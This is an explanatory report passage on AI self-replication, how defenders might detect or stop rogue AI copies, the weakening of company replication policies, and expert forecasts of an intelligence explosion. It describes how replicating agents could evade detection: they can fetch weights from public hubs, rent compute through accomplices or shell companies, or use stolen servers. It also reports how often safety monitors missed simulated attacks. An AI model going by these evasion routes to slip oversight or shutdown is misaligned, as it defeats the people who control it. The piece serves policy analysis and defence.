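A replicator that carries a language model is far larger than an ordinary worm, so a company that never runs AI models could treat a very large transfer or heavy GPU use by a new program as a warning sign. Companies that run such models every day would find Palisade's agents harder to spot, especially since the agents used several transfer methods. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, which looks the same as a legitimate developer's download.

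In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people outside the AI companies could monitor. After interviewing 14 specialists, they judged traffic to inference providers, the companies that run large models for customers, to be the most reliable detection point. The strongest models need so much hardware that an agent using one usually has to contact such a provider at every step of its reasoning. They rated the feasibility of detecting replication itself as low without special access for regulators.

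Monitoring traffic to model providers works only against agents that depend on those providers. A copy running its own weights on a captured graphics card sends no such traffic. Defenders would therefore find it easiest to detect replicators that use the most capable models, and much harder to detect smaller, self-contained systems. This helps defenders while small models remain weak, but less so as those models improve.

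AI companies are also developing ways to halt their own systems in an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the speed of Palisade's agents, an AI could make about one copy of itself in that time, if the alarm sounded at the start. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. A procedure that relies on such monitors would often come too late, and it can't stop a copy that has already left the company's computers.

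In the near term, Bollinger and colleagues worry more about agents that never escape. As an agent proves useful, its operators check it less carefully and lose track of what it has done. They may then be slow to stop it because their organisation has come to depend on it.

### Money and chips

Cutting off payment would work against copies that rent their computers. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) regards acquiring it as virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easily exchanged for goods and services. But the agent still needs someone to sell it computing power. Cloud companies could demand proof of identity and watch for customers who keep renting GPUs through new accounts. The more machines a replicator rents, the more visible it becomes. It could get around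 the checks with a human accomplice or a shell company, or avoid them entirely by using stolen servers.

A stricter version would build the control into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need better protection against sophisticated attacks. It adds that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to include it. The rule would not affect chips already in use, and it would not affect phones, TV boxes and ordinary graphics cards unless it covered them. Licensing could therefore limit copies of the largest models much better than copies of small ones.

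### The drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three measures the United States could take alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened human survival. It finds none of them reliable.

One way to try to stop a spreading AI would be to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion creates a field strong enough to do this over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside. Metal siding without windows weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded targets. The pulses would also wreck the power grid that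 people need, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage but be very hard to achieve. Vermeer describes three methods:

- Withdrawing the routes by which networks find one another would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Twelve organisations run the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numeric addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep most look-ups working for about a day, and a program can use the numeric addresses directly.
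- There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but not stop it.

Even a complete internet shutdown would leave existing copies running. It would slow copying, but it would also slow removal because people could not coordinate online, so it might lower R by less than expected.

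The third measure is to release other software against the replicator. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin" that compete with it for computing power, and "hunter/killer" AI that deletes it. Such programs could run on whole data centres, while the replicator would have to use whatever computing power it could find. One precedent is Welchia, a worm that in 2003 spread to computers infected with another worm, Blaster, deleted it and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia's traffic then overloaded many of the networks it was meant to help. A program capable of defeating an advanced replicator might also be hard to control.

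These measures are meant for an extreme scenario, in which the AI can survive without people to maintain its hardware. No system in the replication tests comes close to being able to do that. Vermeer expects that more local steps, such as cutting power to a particular data centre, would be better whenever defenders know where the copies are. Defenders would also need to work out who or what is responsible for an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

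### Why nobody can recall released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete and permanent copy. The model can run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't disable it. A website that hosts the weights can delete its own copy but not the ones people have already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back.

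Releasing a safer model later doesn't solve the problem, because people can keep using the old one or train the new one not to refuse. Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before release, but an agent may be able to look it up, as the Toronto worm did.

Eradication of an open-weight replicator would therefore never be final, because anyone with the weights and a suitable harness could start it again. If R were 2, each new attempt with a single copy would have an even chance of taking off, and the chance that at least one of five attempts took off would be 97%. If defenders kept R at 0.67, each attempt would die out after about three copies. Lasting protection depends on keeping networks in a state where new outbreaks fail, much as public health services keep measles from spreading.

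### Rules on replication

People have proposed limits on AI self-replication since before any AI system could copy itself. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a January 2017 conference in California, call for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The "red line" that the Fudan group cited came from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. Like the Principles, it is not binding, but it is much stricter because it rules out the ability itself instead of calling for safeguards. It also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.

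The leading companies, however, have loosened their policies on autonomous replication, as Air and colleagues document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for its stronger "ASL-3" protections. In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that didn't require those protections, and in version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, moving autonomous replication from the risks it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer holds up a release.

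These changes look careless because they came while the success rate in AISI's replication tests was rising from 5% to 60%. They can reasonably be defended on the grounds that copying files to an undefended machine does little harm by itself, and that whether copies spread depends largely on hacking skill, which OpenAI still tracks. But a separate threshold would have forced a company to consider the whole sequence, including how long copies could survive, before releasing a model. Neither company's policy covers other developers' open-weight models, and those were the models that copied their own weights in Palisade's tests.

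## What researchers and forecasters expect

The need for such rules depends partly on how soon AI systems might improve themselves without human help, and researchers disagree widely about that. Expert forecasts are weaker evidence than experiments, but they can show which arguments persuade people who know the work, and some earlier forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### Company and university researchers

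*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four others used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 expressed both the worry and the doubt. The most common doubt, raised in 11 interviews, was about limited computing power. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. In the outside trials of 2026, agents also failed at deciding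 what to research.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but many may have been convinced before they saw it.

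The figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those worried about the subject may have been more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts, including contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

### Larger surveys

The research project AI Impacts runs the largest surveys that ask about an intelligence explosion. Its October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Each answered one of three related questions, one of which presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Most respondents to that question gave the argument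 about an even chance or less of being broadly correct. The argument starts from automated research and development, so the answers don't predict when that automation will happen.

A newer edition of the AI Impacts survey appeared in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 replies. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

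These dates depend on how the question is asked. In the same survey, the 50% date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Such machines should be able to do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

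Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent but much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 26% said that recursive self-improvement already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% thought it would take between 3 and 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. Even if the sample was random, the 26% figure could be off by eight or nine points. The poll's definition allowed some human involvement, so researchers who agreed about the facts could have disagreed about whether those facts met the definition.

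### The warning from 22 researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent case for taking that possibility seriously. The paper dates from 28 September (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026). Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote for themselves, not their employers (Qubit, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói*, 2026).

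The mechanism is the loop from the earlier growth models, in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce that builds the next ones. The paper estimates the size of this workforce from computing power. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one working day. That output is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

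Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could limit an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more. They think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, but call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that direct evidence on slow processes is lacking.

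They calculate that full automation would speed up progress to ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, if returns to research stayed at the level of recent estimates and nothing else got in the way. In this calculation, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months.

The inputs are much less certain than that result suggests. The estimates come from three subfields of AI research, and in two the plausible range includes returns below 1, which would make progress fade. The calculation sets λ, which measures how much extra researchers contribute, at 1.40, although Jones's growth model caps it at 1. With λ at 1 and the same overall return, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is slower but still very fast. The paper is not an independent check on the earlier growth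 models, since Davidson, Eth and Korinek helped to write both.

The expectation that automation could be about two years away is based on the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The paper tentatively extends the faster trend and finds that AI would be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, two years of doubling every three months gives about 2,900 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, while doubling every seven months gives about 120 hours, or three weeks.

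Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity and expertise to notice problems. A system with harmful aims could then corrupt its successors, or escape and form networks that are hard to contain. They write that, at the extreme, this could lead to human extinction. Society would also have less time to adapt, and a state or company with a modest lead could turn it into a decisive one.

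They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, possibly to inspectors based on site, as American nuclear regulators are at power plants. They also want governments to prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, consider limits on how fast capabilities may rise, and write emergency plans. The paper concedes that badly designed controls could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

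### Dated forecasts

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided, and he did not expect one in 2026. His case rests on benchmarks that AI mastered quickly. On a test of reproducing published research, for example, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks that AI research may seldom need them. He wrote this before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which weaken that doubt, at least for mathematics.

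In a debate on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Clark's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than they appear, because Erdil's event demands more. Someone who gave Clark's event a 60% chance, and thought it would then have a one-in-three chance of leading to Erdil's before 2029, would agree with both.

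| Forecast | Event | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on the December 2024 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Portfolio, on the same survey | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if the recent trend continues |
| Clark | AI research and development without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
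| Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

Some of the strongest warnings give no numbers. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Because his forecast has no probability or date, nobody can score it unless that loss of control happens.

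### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the best-known sceptical position, that AI is a normal technology. They expect AI, like electricity, to be very powerful but to change the world slowly, because people and organisations have to adapt to it. They also expect people to remain in control of it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, presents two pictures of AI research adapted from Kapoor. In the first, AI speeds up some tasks and the rest hold progress back, as in the earlier example, where the 5% of work left to people limited the speed-up to 20 times. In the second, the work keeps growing, because each time AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs a contribution AI can't yet make. Progress may then be very fast, but people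 stay central to it.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid gains in ability were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Hinton's best-known mistake supports this distinction between ability and economic effect. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within five years, which he now calls "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). AI did learn to read scans, but the number of scans rose as they became cheaper, and radiologists do much more than read them.

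These are good reasons to expect AI to change the economy more slowly than its test scores suggest. They apply less to an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, where the staff are eager to adopt AI, already have the data and do nearly all their work on computers. Research could speed up there long before any effect appeared in employment figures.

### The forecasters' record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

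| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
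| Effect on employment and GDP by now | Little (most forecasters) | Little |

Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that median predictions of end-of-2025 scores on several benchmarks were mostly close. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the prediction for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low.

Some of the mistakes on Todd's list share a cause. He explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that many forecasters, himself included, expected it to return at least partly to the older trend. That one misjudgement would make forecasts of test scores, revenue and task length all too low. If progress slowed, the forecasters who now look most accurate could all be wrong at the same time.

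The record weakens the argument that there will be no intelligence explosion because AI will improve slowly. Automated research now looks likelier to come early than it did in 2024. The record is much less useful for predicting what would happen after that. Forecasters could extend a past trend for every quantity Todd scored, but an intelligence explosion would break the trend, and nobody has observed the returns to research once AI does all of it. The few old forecasts of the explosion itself erred in the other direction, by expecting it too soon. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century.

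The outcome will be weak evidence of who forecast best. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. The evidence favours the first by only three to one if the event happens, and the second by two to one if it doesn't. People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. When the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked for ranges that would contain the right answer 90% of the time, the ranges on one question were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could be right.

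### Why new data may not settle the dispute

More measurements would help only a limited amount. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary evidence. At the time of the workshop, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame poor software tools that engineers would soon fix.

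The figures published since then can also be read in two ways. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision has risen to 26%. This looks like the start of a takeover if the remaining tasks are of the same kind, but if AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, it will soon run out of them.

If a company produced several successive models without any human contribution, the view that researchers always find new work would be hard to defend. But Toner and colleagues point out that signs of progress on the hardest tasks, such as setting research direction, may not appear until shortly before full automation. They still want companies to disclose more, including how they divide research spending between staff and AI and whether people keep moving to new kinds of work.

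### Questions about copying and opacity

Researchers have answered far fewer questions about self-replication. Field and colleagues asked an optional question about a treaty to prevent AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves, but they report no separate result for it. The question also combined copying with improving, so even complete results would not have shown which of the two worried people.

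Opacity has received a little more attention. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, most respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. One company researcher told Field and colleagues to watch for three milestones: nobody understands how a model works, the model stops reasoning in readable text, and it achieves things people could not understand even with its best explanation.

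In the December 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. This is the most quoted number on loss of control, and it covers every way AI could cause either outcome, including those that don't involve an AI system copying itself.
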